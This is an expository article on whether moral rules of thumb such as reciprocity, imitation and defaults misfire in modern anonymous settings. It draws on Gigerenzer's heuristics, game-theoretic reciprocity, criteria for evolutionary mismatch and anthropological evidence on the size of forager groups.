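# Mismatch between moral heuristics and changed social environments

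## Moral rules of thumb and the environments they fit

People handle much of moral life with simple rules, and returning favours is among the most familiar. The rule works well between neighbours. Someone who lends a ladder in May can expect help with the fence in June, and neighbours soon stop lending to a household that borrows but never lends. Strangers who deal with each other only once, perhaps through a website, and never learn each other's real names lack this protection, because whoever is helped first can leave without returning the favour.

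Psychologists, biologists, economists and philosophers have all taken an interest in rules that suited the setting where they took shape but serve people badly in a later one. When the rule is an evolved trait, biologists call the resulting harm evolutionary mismatch. Social settings have changed so much that such failures may now be common. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, observe that single dealings between anonymous partners in a global market increasingly replace long associations among relatives, neighbours and members of the same village. Evidence is needed to show whether the rules people carry into these new dealings fail there, and the answer may differ from rule to rule.

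### Heuristics and ecological rationality

A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or acting that uses only a little of the available information. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who did much to bring the term into the study of morality, adds that a person following a heuristic does not try to compute the best available action. In *Moral Satisficing* (2010), he calls this way of deciding "satisficing", a word he takes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon.

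A heuristic can save time and also give better results than a full calculation when data are limited. Gigerenzer's example comes from investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of computing the optimal portfolio, but when he invested for his own retirement he divided his money equally among the options. With fifty options, an investor would need about 500 years of stock data before the optimising method did better than equal division, because estimates from shorter records contain too much error.

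Ecological rationality is the degree to which a heuristic achieves its goal in a particular environment. Simon compared the mind and the environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, because nobody can work out how scissors cut by inspecting only one blade. Todd and Gigerenzer's *Environments That Make Us Smart* describes research based on this idea, in which psychologists try to find out which simple rules people use and then explain the rules' success by how information is structured where people use them.

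A small change in circumstances can make a rule miss its goal, as a family example that Gigerenzer borrows shows. Many parents want to give each child the same amount of time over the whole of childhood, so they divide each day's time equally. Suppose that children are born three years apart and leave home at eighteen, and that the parents have one unit of time to give each year. Two children get 10.5 units each, because the elder has three years alone with the parents at the start and the younger has three at the end. With three children, the totals are 8.5, 7 and 8.5. The middle child gets less because they never have the parents alone, even though these parents follow the same rule and are as fair-minded as the parents of two.

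### Gigerenzer's account of moral behaviour

Gigerenzer argues that much moral behaviour rests on social heuristics, which are good or bad only relative to the environments in which people use them. He offers four as a starting point: doing what most of one's peers do, dividing resources equally, leaving a default alone, and playing tit-for-tat, which means being kind at the first meeting and then copying whatever the partner did last. He avoids the phrase "moral heuristics" because he thinks the same rules govern choices with no moral content. For instance, drivers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey could choose between a costlier insurance policy with a full right to sue and a cheaper one without it. The costlier policy was the default in Pennsylvania, where 79% bought it. The cheaper policy was the default in New Jersey, where only 30% bought the costlier one.

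Gigerenzer's main moral case is organ donation. In a survey, 69% of Danes and 81% of Swedes said they would be willing to donate an organ after death. About 4% of Danes and 86% of Swedes were actually potential donors. Danish law at the time counted people as donors only if they had explicitly declared it, while Swedish law counted everyone who had not objected. Gigerenzer argues that most people in both countries follow the default rule, so differences in character or sympathy have little to do with the gap. The results of an online experiment, in which Americans imagined moving to a new state, are consistent with this. More than 80% stayed donors when donation was the default, and only about half as many became donors when the default was not to donate.

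The organ donation case is good evidence that environment matters, but weaker evidence of how much it matters. A person whom the law counts as a donor may never have thought about the question, so part of the gap between Denmark and Sweden reflects how the law classifies people who made no choice. Actual donation rates differ far less. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that they are 25–30% higher on average in countries with presumed consent, after accounting for other causes.

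He concedes a more general weakness, which is that nobody has a near-complete list of social heuristics or a systematic theory of the environments that go with them. A clever psychologist who is free to choose both the heuristic and the environment could explain almost any behaviour after the fact. The account has real content only where someone names the rule and the relevant feature of the setting beforehand, and also names the goal used to judge success.

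Gigerenzer presents his account of moral heuristics as a description of how people behave. It may help people who want more organ donors to recruit them, but it cannot establish whether anyone should become a donor. Gigerenzer (2008) had already written in *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?* that heuristics "are not normative ideals", although their existence "poses normative questions". Imitating one's peers can lead a person to give to charity or to join in discrimination against a minority. Loyalty may hold a criminal gang together effectively, and so fit the gang's circumstances, while only harming the shopkeepers who pay it for protection. A heuristic is ecologically rational if it achieves some goal in some environment, but psychology cannot settle whether that goal is worth achieving.

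### Why meeting again matters

For returning favours, it is possible to say quite exactly which feature of the setting does the work. The standard tool is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to help the other. Helping costs the helper c and gives the other player b, where b is larger than c. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, sets out the payoffs in this form, with each entry showing what the player on the left receives:

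| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player helps** | b − c | −c |
| **Player refuses** | b | 0 |

In a one-shot encounter, where two people will not meet again, each is better off by c if they refuse to help, whatever the other does. If both reason this way and refuse, each gets nothing, although each would have gained b − c if both had helped.

Now let the same two people meet repeatedly, and let w be the probability, after each meeting, that there will be another. Suppose that one of them plays tit-for-tat. If the other refuses to help today, he saves c. At the next meeting, if there is one, his partner will refuse in turn and he will lose b. The expected loss is w times b, so refusing is a bad bargain whenever wb is greater than c, or

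w > c/b.

The same condition holds if he plans to refuse for ever. He then collects b once and nothing afterwards, whereas two steady helpers each collect b − c at every meeting, and the expected number of meetings is 1/(1 − w). If a favour costs 1 and is worth 3 to the person who receives it, the threshold for w is one third. When the chance of meeting again is one half, the pair can expect two meetings, and steady helping earns each of them 4, against 3 for a cheat. When the same pair's chance of meeting again is only one fifth, they can expect 1.25 meetings, and helping earns 2.5, so a cheat does better.

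The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated game. Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, recalls the finding that cooperation based on reciprocity can be stable provided "the shadow of the future is long enough", a phrase that is still used for this condition.

The result gives a condition under which reciprocity can last, but it does not guarantee that reciprocity will get started. Where everyone else refuses to help, a lone player of tit-for-tat loses c to each new partner. Nowak and Sigmund report that a small cluster of such players can still take hold, because their long runs of mutual help make up for what they lose to others. With the same favour as before and a 90% chance of meeting again, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each from their partnership, and each loses 1 in a partnership with someone who always refuses. They come out ahead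 if more than one in 21 of their partnerships is with another tit-for-tat player.

Mistakes also cause trouble for tit-for-tat. If one of two players using the rule accidentally refuses to cooperate, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and the quarrel can go on indefinitely. Gigerenzer compares this to a vendetta and mentions a more patient variant, tit-for-two-tats, in which a player retaliates only after two refusals in a row. So even among people who meet constantly, the best version of the rule depends on how often they misread or fail each other.

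Direct reciprocity, the only kind considered so far, means helping someone because that person may help you later. Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because others will learn of it and treat you accordingly. To isolate indirect reciprocity, Nowak and Sigmund describe a model in which people meet at random, one able to give help and the other in need of it, and no pair meets twice. A victim therefore can't retaliate against a cheat directly. He could stop helping everybody, but that would punish many innocent people before it reached the cheat. Without repeated meetings, third parties have to do the punishing, and for that they must know what the cheat did.

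### The features that make up a setting

"Small and familiar" and "large and anonymous" are each a bundle of several features, and the two kinds of reciprocity depend on different ones. At least seven may matter separately. Three everyday settings, described roughly, show how freely they combine:

| Feature | Village shop | Motorway café | Online auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | A few hundred | Thousands passing through | Millions |
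| Repetition | Weekly or daily | Almost none | Rare with any one seller |
| Visible faces | Yes | Yes | No |
| Identifiability | By name and family | Slight | By account name |
| Shared knowledge of conduct | Gossip | Almost none | Public ratings |
| Ease of leaving | Low | Very high | High, but a good rating stays behind |
| Number of witnesses | Few, all acquainted | Several, all strangers | Anyone who reads the reviews |

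People in the café meet face to face but don't expect to deal with each other again. The auction is enormous and its users don't see each other, but even those who will never deal with each other again have reason to behave well, because buyers leave ratings. On the reasoning above, conduct should be better in the auction than in the café, although a prediction based on group size alone would rank the auction worst of the three.

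Experimenters can vary some of these features separately. In the studies of indirect reciprocity that Nowak and Sigmund review, players usually do not meet face to face, and they know that the person they help will never be able to help them in return. Many give money anyway. They give more often when the experimenters tell them how the recipient has treated others, which changes the shared knowledge of conduct without adding face-to-face contact or repeated interaction.

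A familiar face is a cue, an observable sign that triggers a rule and stands in for something people can't observe, in this case how likely they are to meet again. The cue is reliable in a village but can mislead elsewhere. A café customer may warm to a friendly waitress he will never see again, while an online seller may feel nothing towards an unseen buyer who will order every month for years.

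### How a rule comes to fit its setting

Rules can become suited to a setting by three routes. The first is genetic evolution. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) gives examples of animals' rules of thumb. An ant judges the size of a possible nest by walking around in it twice and registering how often the second path crosses the first. In a nest of half the area, the crossings are 1.96 times as frequent. A peahen inspects only three or four peacocks and chooses one of them. Natural selection can refine such rules very finely, but it works through differences in reproduction, and humans have only about forty generations in a thousand years, at about 25 years per generation.

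Cultural transmission is much quicker than genetic change. People copy their parents, their peers and whoever seems successful, and Gigerenzer stresses that this imitation lets them accumulate what earlier generations learned. Norms, the shared standards of permitted behaviour that people enforce through their reactions to one another, spread this way and can change within a lifetime. For example, Europeans long treated smoking in company as a matter of taste, but many came to regard it as a wrong done to others.

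The third route is individual learning. A person tries a rule, sees the results, and keeps or drops it. This may take only a few days, but it depends on feedback, and some settings provide very little. A shopkeeper who is rude to a regular customer notices when the customer stops coming, but someone who is rude to a passing stranger may never learn what harm it did to either of them.

Nowak and Sigmund assume only that successful strategies spread, whether by inheritance, imitation or learning, and the threshold for reciprocity, w > c/b, is the same in each case. How a rule spreads matters a great deal after a setting changes, because it affects how long a badly fitting rule is likely to survive. The source of a given rule is often hard to identify, since one piece of behaviour can draw on all three. The Center for Adaptive Behavior and Cognition's *Research Report 2009–2010*, from Gigerenzer's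 group in Berlin, counts emotions and social norms among the things that can act as heuristics. A person who returns a favour may rely on an evolved ability to recognise individuals, a norm of gratitude learned from parents, and private experience of which acquaintances return favours. If that person trusts the wrong stranger online, the error could come from any of these, and private experience would probably change fastest.

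## What a claim of mismatch has to show

Someone who trusts a dishonest stranger online might have made the same mistake in a village if the stranger was a good enough liar. To show that the change of setting caused the mistake, an investigator has to compare how the same heuristic performs in both settings.

In *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024) describe this comparison in terms of a trait (T), the environment in which it evolved (E1) and a new environment (E2). There is a mismatch if T does harm in E2 that it did not do in E1.

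The trait need not have been useful in its original environment. Birds on remote islands often evolve to have no fear of mammals. This may have left them freer to do other things, or it may have been a harmless loss, like the loss of eyesight in cave animals. Either way, their lack of fear becomes disastrous when predatory mammals arrive.

### Insects on solar panels

In the clearest case that Lloyd and colleagues describe, aquatic insects searching for water often land on solar panels instead and lay eggs there, which do not survive. A plausible explanation is that the insects find water by the polarised light it reflects, meaning light whose waves vibrate mainly in one direction. Horváth and colleagues tested this in 2010 by measuring the light reflected from panels and water, and by giving several species a choice of surfaces. The panels reflected polarised light even more strongly than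 water did, and the insects preferred them.

The researchers then added white borders that do not polarise light, and the panels became 10 to 26 times less attractive. This is strong evidence, because the borders changed the suspected cue and left the rest of the panel as it was. The case also supplies nearly everything on the list of evidence that Lloyd and colleagues draw up:

| What the evidence should establish | Insects and solar panels |
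|---|---|
| Which population has the trait | The whole species, on a simplifying assumption |
| What the trait is | Attraction to surfaces that reflect polarised light |
| That offspring inherit it | Inferred, since the behaviour is complex and essential to reproduction |
| That it existed in the original environment, and helped there if the claim says so | It leads insects to ponds, which still exist |
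| That it does harm in the new environment | Eggs laid on panels are lost |
| How it produces both results | Panels and water give off the same cue |

Few cases are as complete as this one, but Lloyd and colleagues hold that a claim becomes more credible as evidence fills more of the rows.

Identifying the trait is often difficult. Atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, may hardly have existed before farming, so the disease can't be the trait people carried from one environment into another. Researchers have to look for older traits, perhaps including a taste for fat and sugar, that lead to disease when combined with a modern diet.

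Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, propose that larger populations, fragmented communities, inequality and constant displays of status increase both actual and perceived competition. They use this to explain hostility, social withdrawal and the obsessive pursuit of status. Like atherosclerosis, these are outcomes rather than traits, so a claim of mismatch would have to identify the trait underlying each one and give evidence that the trait did less harm before.

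Lloyd and colleagues take their example of a trait passed on by culture from the political scientist Robert Putnam, who studied Italy after it decentralised its government in the 1970s. The northern provinces, where trade guilds had long encouraged cooperation among equals, governed themselves much more efficiently than the southern ones. Southern social organisation came from a military empire, in which people competed with their peers for the favour of superiors. If this explanation is right, habits that southerners had passed on for about a thousand years did harm once their provinces had to run their own affairs.

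### A worked example: helping newcomers

Some invented numbers show how the comparison works for a moral rule. Suppose that the people of a village help every newcomer who asks. A favour costs the helper 1. If the two meet again, the newcomer returns a favour worth 3, which leaves the helper 2 ahead. If they never meet again, the helper has simply lost 1. When a proportion q of newcomers come back, the average result for the helper is

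2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1.

If 90% of newcomers come back, the rule gains an average of 1.7 per newcomer. If the same people move to a roadside settlement where only 10% come back, it loses an average of 0.7. The rule breaks even at a return rate of one third, as tit-for-tat did with the same payoffs. The move changes how many newcomers come back, but not how gullible the helpers are or how grateful the newcomers are.

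Even in the village, one favour in ten goes unreturned, and these losses are not evidence of mismatch. Bourrat and Griffiths explain why in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, using two identical organisms, one of which a falling tree happens to crush. The crushed one would have done better elsewhere, but its traits had nothing to do with its death. Evolutionary mismatch depends on expected success, averaged over the conditions that a population meets. They also discuss the water flea, which grows defensive armour when it detects chemical traces of predators. Some fleas grow armour and then live in pools without predators, where it wastes resources. Even the best possible rule for growing armour will make such errors at a predictable rate, because the traces are an imperfect guide.

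The village rule is crude, but a more selective one would be only slightly better at best. Someone who could tell exactly which newcomers would return, and helped only those, would earn 1.8 per newcomer instead of 1.7. Someone whose guesses were right four times in five would earn only 1.42, because he would turn away too many people who would have come back. A habit of helping everybody could therefore last in such a place.

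### What counts as harm

These figures include only the helper's gains. If a favour is also worth 3 to the newcomer, the two together gain 2 even if they never meet again. At the roadside, the rule therefore leaves helpers worse off but benefits people overall.

Lloyd and colleagues usually define harm as a loss of reproductive fitness, which is roughly an organism's tendency to leave offspring. They also allow losses of welfare, because they want a painful disease of old age to count even if it has almost no effect on reproduction. Bourrat and Griffiths reply that researchers in evolutionary medicine consistently use fitness in their definitions and models, and speak of well-being mainly when writing for the public.

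Health and reproductive fitness can vary independently. Morris (2019), in *Be fruitful and multiply*, imagines a childless woman of thirty who has had her fallopian tubes tied and is an only child of only children. Her chance of passing on her genes, directly or through relatives, stays close to zero whether her health improves or collapses.

Suppose that this woman lives at the roadside and helps every stranded driver, although hardly any of them come back. Her rule can't reduce her fitness, so by that standard it does no harm. But she loses money and sleep, and unless she enjoys the work her welfare suffers. The rule defeats her own aims if she hopes to gain loyal friends, but serves them if she wants the drivers to get home. By many moral standards her conduct is good, since each driver gains more than she loses.

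Anyone who claims a mismatch therefore has to say which standard they are using. Welfare and personal aims are usually the most practical standards for everyday conduct, because nobody can measure what a single act of politeness does to fitness. But they are less closely tied to evolution, because natural selection favours traits that increase reproduction, and such traits may never have made anybody happy. A moral standard adds another difficulty, because showing that a rule now fails at its old task does not show that people ought to give it up.

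### Disputes over the definition

Philosophers also disagree about what the new environment should be compared with. Morris (2018), in *Stranger in a strange land*, proposes the best possible environment, the one in which an organism's fitness would be highest, and counts any shortfall from it as mismatch. Bourrat and Griffiths object that this makes almost every living thing mismatched. Rainforest trees, for example, would grow better with more nitrogen, so they would count as badly mismatched to the soils in which they evolved. The definition would also stop mismatch from explaining why organisms do badly, because calling them mismatched would mean only that conditions could be better.

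Bourrat and Griffiths also reject another definition, which doesn't require harm and counts as mismatch any change that prevents a trait from producing the effect for which natural selection favoured it. By this definition, a mouse in a house without cats would be mismatched because it has no use for its ability to escape from them, even though it is better off. Bourrat and Griffiths answer that the mouse is coping perfectly well. Mice have always lived in some places with cats and some without, and they become less fearful where it is safe.

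In their own account, mismatch occurs when the environment changes by more than an organism can adjust to, whether through evolution, development or short-term bodily responses. This is the most useful of the definitions for studying moral rules. Comparing rules with those of an ideal society would make every rule that people have ever followed count as mismatched. If mismatch didn't require harm, a wary traveller would be mismatched to a town with no thieves. The emphasis on adjustment also matters because people can learn. A helper who notices within a week that roadside newcomers never return, and stops lending them money, has adjusted, so the brief loss doesn't show mismatch. The stronger candidates are rules that people keep following after the setting has changed.

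### The charge of storytelling

Critics often dismiss evolutionary explanations of behaviour as "just-so stories". Lloyd and colleagues answer that a just-so story is only an untested hypothesis, and that every hypothesis begins untested. They see no reason to think evolutionary hypotheses are less testable than others. Researchers can sometimes establish facts about a very distant past. For instance, RuBisCO, an enzyme that plants and many other organisms use to capture carbon, evolved when the atmosphere contained no free oxygen, and oxygen now interferes with that process. Lloyd and colleagues add that where mismatch may cause much human misery, the difficulty of testing it is a reason to try harder.

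This is a good defence of mismatch as a kind of hypothesis, but it doesn't support a claim that nobody has tested. The insects' original environment still exists, so researchers can compare a pond and a panel side by side. They can't do that with early human societies, and the evidence about those societies is disputed. Claims about them are therefore as open to after-the-fact storytelling as Gigerenzer's account of social heuristics. The insect explanation avoids this problem because it led to a prediction that could have failed. If the insects had kept landing on panels with white borders, that would have been evidence against the explanation.

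### Three forms of mismatch

A rule can stop working because its cue no longer tracks the fact it stood for. This happens to the insects, and also to the helpers at the roadside if they treat a request for help as a sign that the newcomer will be around to repay it. Lloyd and colleagues describe a more surprising case from the Second World War, when a German blockade caused a seven-month famine in the Netherlands. People who were in the womb during the famine later had unusually high rates of diet-related disease. The leading explanation is that food before birth used to reliably predict food later in life, so the foetus developed a metabolism suited to scarcity, but food became plentiful after the famine ended.

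In other cases the cue is still accurate, but the consequences of acting on it have changed. Bourrat and Griffiths discuss a hypothesis about obesity that illustrates this, in which people keep eating until they have had a fixed amount of protein. If protein supplies 14% of the energy in their food, they take in about 6.1 units of energy from fat and carbohydrate for each unit from protein. If its share falls to 12.5%, they take in 7 units, an increase of 14%. The body still registers protein correctly, but reaching the target now means eating more fat and carbohydrate. Bourrat and Griffiths offer this only as an illustration, since the causes of human obesity remain unsettled. A social equivalent would be a man who vouches for his friends. He may judge their honesty as well as his grandfather did, but his grandfather risked a sack of grain if a friend defaulted, while he has guaranteed a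 mortgage and could lose his house.

Each act can also be proportionate while their sum is not. Suppose a family's house burns down and thirty neighbouring households each bring a bag of clothes. The family is well provided for. If news of the fire spreads online and thirty thousand households do the same, the family has to find storage for far more clothes than it can use. Every giver has judged the need correctly and given a sensible amount, but none of them can see how much has been given in total. Rebukes can accumulate in the same way. An investigator would have to look at the total to find this form of mismatch, because examining the givers one at a time would reveal nothing wrong.

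### Other explanations for the same trouble

Bad results in a new setting have many possible causes. If complaints about cheating increase after a market moves online, the simplest explanation may be self-interest. Sellers who are unlikely to be caught have more to gain by cheating, and those who cheat for this reason are following a rule that serves them well. One test is to change the penalties. Calculating sellers should respond quickly once they know about the change, while those guided by an old habit should respond more slowly.

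A second possibility is that different people are taking part. Honest shopkeepers may have stayed in the high street while habitual cheats went online, in which case no individual has changed. Researchers can check this by following the same sellers in both markets. Greater visibility can also increase complaints without an increase in cheating. A dishonest sale that three neighbours once heard about may now appear in a review that thousands read, so researchers should compare the number of dishonest sales per hundred rather than the number of complaints each person sees.

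Finally, the rule may always have been bad. Perhaps buyers trusted smooth talkers in the old market too, and lost just as much money. In the Italian case too, competing for the favour of superiors may have harmed southern Italians for the whole thousand years, and the reforms of the 1970s may only have made the harm easier to measure. The habit would count as mismatch only if it did some harm under self-government that it had not done before.

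These explanations can be true together. A seller may cheat out of cold calculation and succeed because his buyers still trust a friendly manner that was once a good sign of honesty. Only the buyers' rule would then be mismatched, so anyone who claims a mismatch should specify whose rule has failed.

### Three repairs

Where a mismatch is real, people can change the rule, restore the cue or change the environment. The roadside example shows how much the choice may matter. When only 10% of newcomers come back, helping everybody loses 0.7 per newcomer. The simplest change of rule, helping nobody, raises the result to zero. A perfectly reliable sign of who will return would raise it to 0.2, but a sign must be right about 82% of the time just to break even, and one that is right 80% of the time still produces a small loss. If the settlement could somehow get 90% of newcomers to come back, the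 old rule would again gain 1.7 per newcomer.

These sums leave out newcomers, who do worst when everyone stops helping. The sums also leave out what a repair would take, and some repairs are impossible. Lloyd and colleagues report that many island birds cannot learn to fear predators, so conservationists have to remove the predators or breed more fearful birds. Newly hatched sea turtles find the sea by the light it reflects, so many crawl inland towards the lights of beach houses and die. Selection against this is very strong, but the turtles may die out before they adapt. Householders can act sooner by shielding their lamps. Lloyd and colleagues have little faith in willpower as a remedy for people, since many have already tried it and failed. They have more hope for arrangements that remove a temptation in advance, such as automatic deductions from pay into savings.

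New arrangements can create new problems. Yong and Kanazawa (2025), in *Why evolutionary mismatches are ubiquitous while evolutionary matches are rare*, argue that technologies meant to satisfy human needs tend to provide too much or too little stimulation, which creates a demand for further remedies. The white borders on the solar panels were cheap and simple, but their design relied on detailed knowledge of the cue the insects respond to.

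Morris suggests a more modest use for the idea of mismatch. Comparing a present environment with an older one can narrow the search for remedies, even when nobody has shown that the change reduced fitness. For example, town officials who suspect that residents are rude because they never meet twice could give them reasons to meet again, then count the rude encounters. The experiment would be worth running even if the evolutionary explanation were wrong.

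## Whether ancestral social life was small and familiar

People who argue that a moral rule no longer fits its setting usually assume that human social instincts evolved in small, stable groups whose members all knew one another. Nobody can observe the societies in which those instincts evolved, and some parts of this assumption have much better support than others.

### Where the premise comes from

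John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist who studied infants' attachment to their parents, coined the term "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" for the past conditions in which natural selection shaped a trait. Laland, in *Evolutionary Psychology*, describes how evolutionary psychologists followed Bowlby and tried to work out which problems the human mind had to solve in those conditions.

The term does not specify what the conditions were. In their primer *Evolutionary Psychology*, Cosmides and Tooby (1993) write that humans' ancestors spent well over 99% of the species' history as hunter-gatherers in "small, nomadic bands of a few dozen individuals". They conclude that people still have minds suited to that life, since even fairly simple evolutionary changes can take tens of thousands of years.

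Primates with larger brains tend to live in larger groups. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar extended this pattern to the human brain and predicted that a person can have about 150 significant relationships. "Dunbar's number" is therefore a projection from other species rather than a count of hunter-gatherers' acquaintances.

Singh and Glowacki (2022) call the whole picture the nomadic-egalitarian model in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*. Its bands move often, own little and have few differences of rank. Even in this model, each band belongs to a wider group of hundreds or a few thousand people who share a language, although most cooperation is within the band.

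### Bands and the people outside them

Recent hunter-gatherers mostly camp in small groups. Hill, Walker and colleagues compared 32 hunter-gatherer societies in *Co-Residence Patterns in Hunter-Gatherer Societies Show Unique Human Social Structure* (2011) and found that the average person lived in a band with about 28 adults. But parents, children, brothers and sisters generally made up less than a tenth of a band, and most members were unrelated to each other.

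Camp sizes also varied widely around the average. Singh and Glowacki cite a 1964 survey of nine Ju/'hoansi (!Kung) camps in southern Africa, which ranged from 9 to 117 people. Among the Mbuti of the Congo Basin, bow hunters lived in camps of about 36 people and net hunters in camps of about 150. Bird, Bird and colleagues (2019), in *Variability in the organization and size of hunter-gatherer groups*, studied the Martu of Australia's Western Desert, whose foraging parties grow and shrink with the quality of the land. They accept that such groups are often small, but find little evidence that the members come from small communities. People move between Martu groups, which links each group to a large society.

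Hill, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates*, interviewed the Northern Ache of Paraguay and the Hadza of Tanzania to find out how many people a forager deals with. The Ache numbered about 560, in some 20 bands, before their first peaceful contact with outsiders in the 1970s. The Hadza in the study numbered about 950, in 49 bands. The researchers paired adults at random with others of the same sex and asked whether they had ever interacted in ways such as talking, sharing food or hunting together. Among the Ache, 87% had spoken with the other person over an average of eleven years, compared with 40% among the Hadza over seven years.

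Hill and colleagues estimate from these answers that an Ache man talks with 290 other men in his lifetime and a Hadza man with 427, whereas a male chimpanzee interacts with about 21 other adult males. Including women and children, they put a forager's social world at about a thousand people, far above Dunbar's 150.

The comparison is not quite fair to Dunbar, because the thousand includes anyone a person has spoken with even once, while his estimate concerns significant relationships. A forager could also know a thousand people but deal with only a small fraction of them in any one year. An Ache adult had about a 21.5% chance of speaking with any given adult of the same sex in a year, so a man would speak with about 36 of the 169 men on the researchers' list.

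### Hunts, battles and settled villages

Foragers also worked together in groups larger than any single band. Boyd and Richerson collect many cases in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*. In 1771 a traveller in northern Canada saw between 350 and 600 people using a driveline, a pair of long barriers that funnel caribou towards waiting hunters. The Yurok of California needed several hundred men each spring to cut timber for a salmon weir, and about 70 to build it. In Alaska, 350 to 400 Iñupiaq raiders attacked a village of about 600 people.

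Boyd and Richerson use this evidence against what they call the mismatch hypothesis, the idea that people cooperate in large modern groups because their instincts evolved for life in a band. Returning favours and punishing shirkers can sustain cooperation among thirty people. But in a battle with 300 fighters, one man who hangs back hardly affects the result, and whoever punishes him bears the whole burden. If cooperating on this scale had been a mistake, natural selection has had a few hundred thousand years to reduce it. They conclude that large-scale cooperation is itself an adaptation, and that it probably depended on language, intelligence and shared norms.

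Boyd and Richerson's argument depends on large-scale cooperation being very old, but most of their detailed cases date from the last 12,000 years. Bison bones at Gran Dolina in Spain come from at least two mass kills about 400,000 years ago, and a site at Salzgitter in Germany holds the remains of many reindeer that hunters killed about 54,000 years ago, probably in one hunt. But bones give only a rough idea of how many hunters took part, and neither group of hunters belonged to our species. Two sites in East Africa suggest communal hunting by early modern humans, but both have other possible explanations. Boyd and Richerson also acknowledge that they looked for cases of large-scale cooperation rather than taking a random sample. Their survey shows that mobile foragers can cooperate in groups of hundreds, but not how common this was.

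Singh and Glowacki argue that some people already lived in large, settled and unequal societies between about 129,000 and 11,500 years ago. Recent foragers have often done so where food is plentiful and reliable. The Calusa of Florida, for example, lived mainly on fish and other aquatic food, and had 50 to 60 villages under a hereditary ruler who collected tribute. People in southern Africa were systematically gathering shellfish by about 160,000 years ago, so similar societies could have formed there.

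Such places could have mattered to human evolution even if they were rare. Singh and Glowacki imagine 500 equal patches of land, 499 of which hold 10 to 16 people per 100 square kilometres, as in Ju/'hoansi country. The last holds 2,500 people per 100 square kilometres, the highest density known among New Guinea's foragers. About a quarter to a third of the population would then live in that one patch.

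Nobody knows how many crowded patches there were. Shell heaps show what people ate, but they are only indirect evidence of how many lived together. The clearest signs of settled or unequal life, such as children's graves full of carved ivory, come mostly from Europe and the Mediterranean and from the last 35,000 years. Singh and Glowacki reply that the sea has since covered much of the coast where older villages would have stood. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't prove that these villages never existed, but their existence remains a conjecture.

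### Wide circles and strangers

Defenders of the premise can answer much of this by noting that people in a wide network need not be strangers. Evolutionary psychologists often trace modern cooperation to life in small groups of people who were not strangers. They could drop the claim that the groups were small and still hold that their members knew one another.

The Hadza interviews support them on this point. Hill and colleagues showed people photographs of adults from dozens of camps, and 72% of the men and 60% of the women could name the person shown. Most of the rest knew something about the person. Large-scale cooperation also used personal ties. *How small-scale societies achieve large-scale cooperation* (Glowacki and Lew-Levy, 2022) includes reputation and lasting exchange relationships among the things that make it possible. Boyd and Richerson describe traders in northern California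 who announced themselves at another tribe's village and asked for their trade partners, as custom entitled them to do. Anyone who robbed them would eventually have to pay compensation. Seashells travelled far inland through chains of such partners, each of whom carried them only a few kilometres.

There is also good evidence for repeated contact, which returning favours depends on. Two Hadza adults picked at random had a 40% chance of speaking within seven years. A pair who had already met were probably more likely than that to meet again, because the same marriages and rituals would keep bringing them together. Within camps, some ties were much closer. *Characterization of hunter-gatherer networks and implications for cumulative culture* describes a study in which Agta and BaYaka foragers wore wireless sensors that recorded who spent time near whom. A few strong friendships connected unrelated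 families.

Ache bands kept the same members for months but not for years. Over longer periods, people met again because they moved around within the same population.

Before writing, people had to deal with each other face to face or through a messenger, so this part of the premise is hard to dispute. They could still form opinions of people they had never seen. Hill and colleagues note that foragers repeatedly hear detailed stories about their companions' acquaintances, some of whom they may later meet.

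The claim that everyone was identifiable is less secure. Boyd and Richerson mention gatherings of 3,000 people for the harvest of bunya fruit in Queensland, where even someone who knew a thousand people would not have known most of the crowd. War also brought people into contact with strangers from whom they expected no favours. Singh and Glowacki argue from modern experiments in which people favour strangers who merely share their shirt colour or taste in paintings. This favouritism makes sense if people once lived in villages of more than a thousand and had to recognise each other by signs of membership. It could also be a by-product of choosing sides among acquaintances, so it is weak evidence about the size of ancient villages.

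Ancestral life therefore probably included strangers, but many of them could probably be traced through their group or a shared acquaintance. It is unknown how often people dealt peacefully with someone they could not trace at all, and several arguments about mismatch depend on this frequency.

### What living foragers can reveal

Most of these figures describe people of the last few centuries, many of whom had long dealt with farmers, traders and governments. Writers use the Ju/'hoansi most often as stand-ins for early humans. Singh and Glowacki report signs that the Ju/'hoansi had hereditary leaders and named landholding groups before herders moved into their territory in the 1920s. According to one estimate, the Mbuti got 60% of their calories by trading with farmers. Rifles let Arctic hunters kill caribou alone, so anthropologists who arrived later rarely saw a communal hunt.

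These changes may have made recent foragers look more scattered and equal than their ancestors were, but the bias may not always be in this direction. Hill and colleagues suggest that hostile neighbours and a lack of long-distance trade may have narrowed the social circles of the Ache and Hadza, while the absence of land ownership may have widened them. Their Ache interviews, held in 2009 and 2010, also relied on memories of life before 1970, although earlier checks had found that people remembered quite accurately who lived with whom.

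*The origins of human cumulative culture* defends the use of living foragers as evidence because they offer valuable insights, even though nobody can reconstruct the early human way of life step by step. Boyd and Richerson argue that anyone who rejects recent foragers as a guide must also reject the twentieth-century fieldwork behind the picture of small bands. Doubts about the forager evidence therefore don't justify assuming by default that early humans lived in small bands.

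### What has changed since

An accurate description of ancestral life isn't enough to establish a mismatch, because genes, culture and habits have all changed since. About 470 generations have passed since the last ice age ended 11,700 years ago. Cosmides and Tooby think complex mental machinery takes far longer to evolve. They may be right, but strengthening or weakening an existing tendency should be easier than evolving a new one. The ability of many adults to digest milk spread within this period, which shows that human evolution did not stop with the Stone Age. But that was a small change affecting one enzyme, so it doesn't show that trust or anger evolved equally fast.

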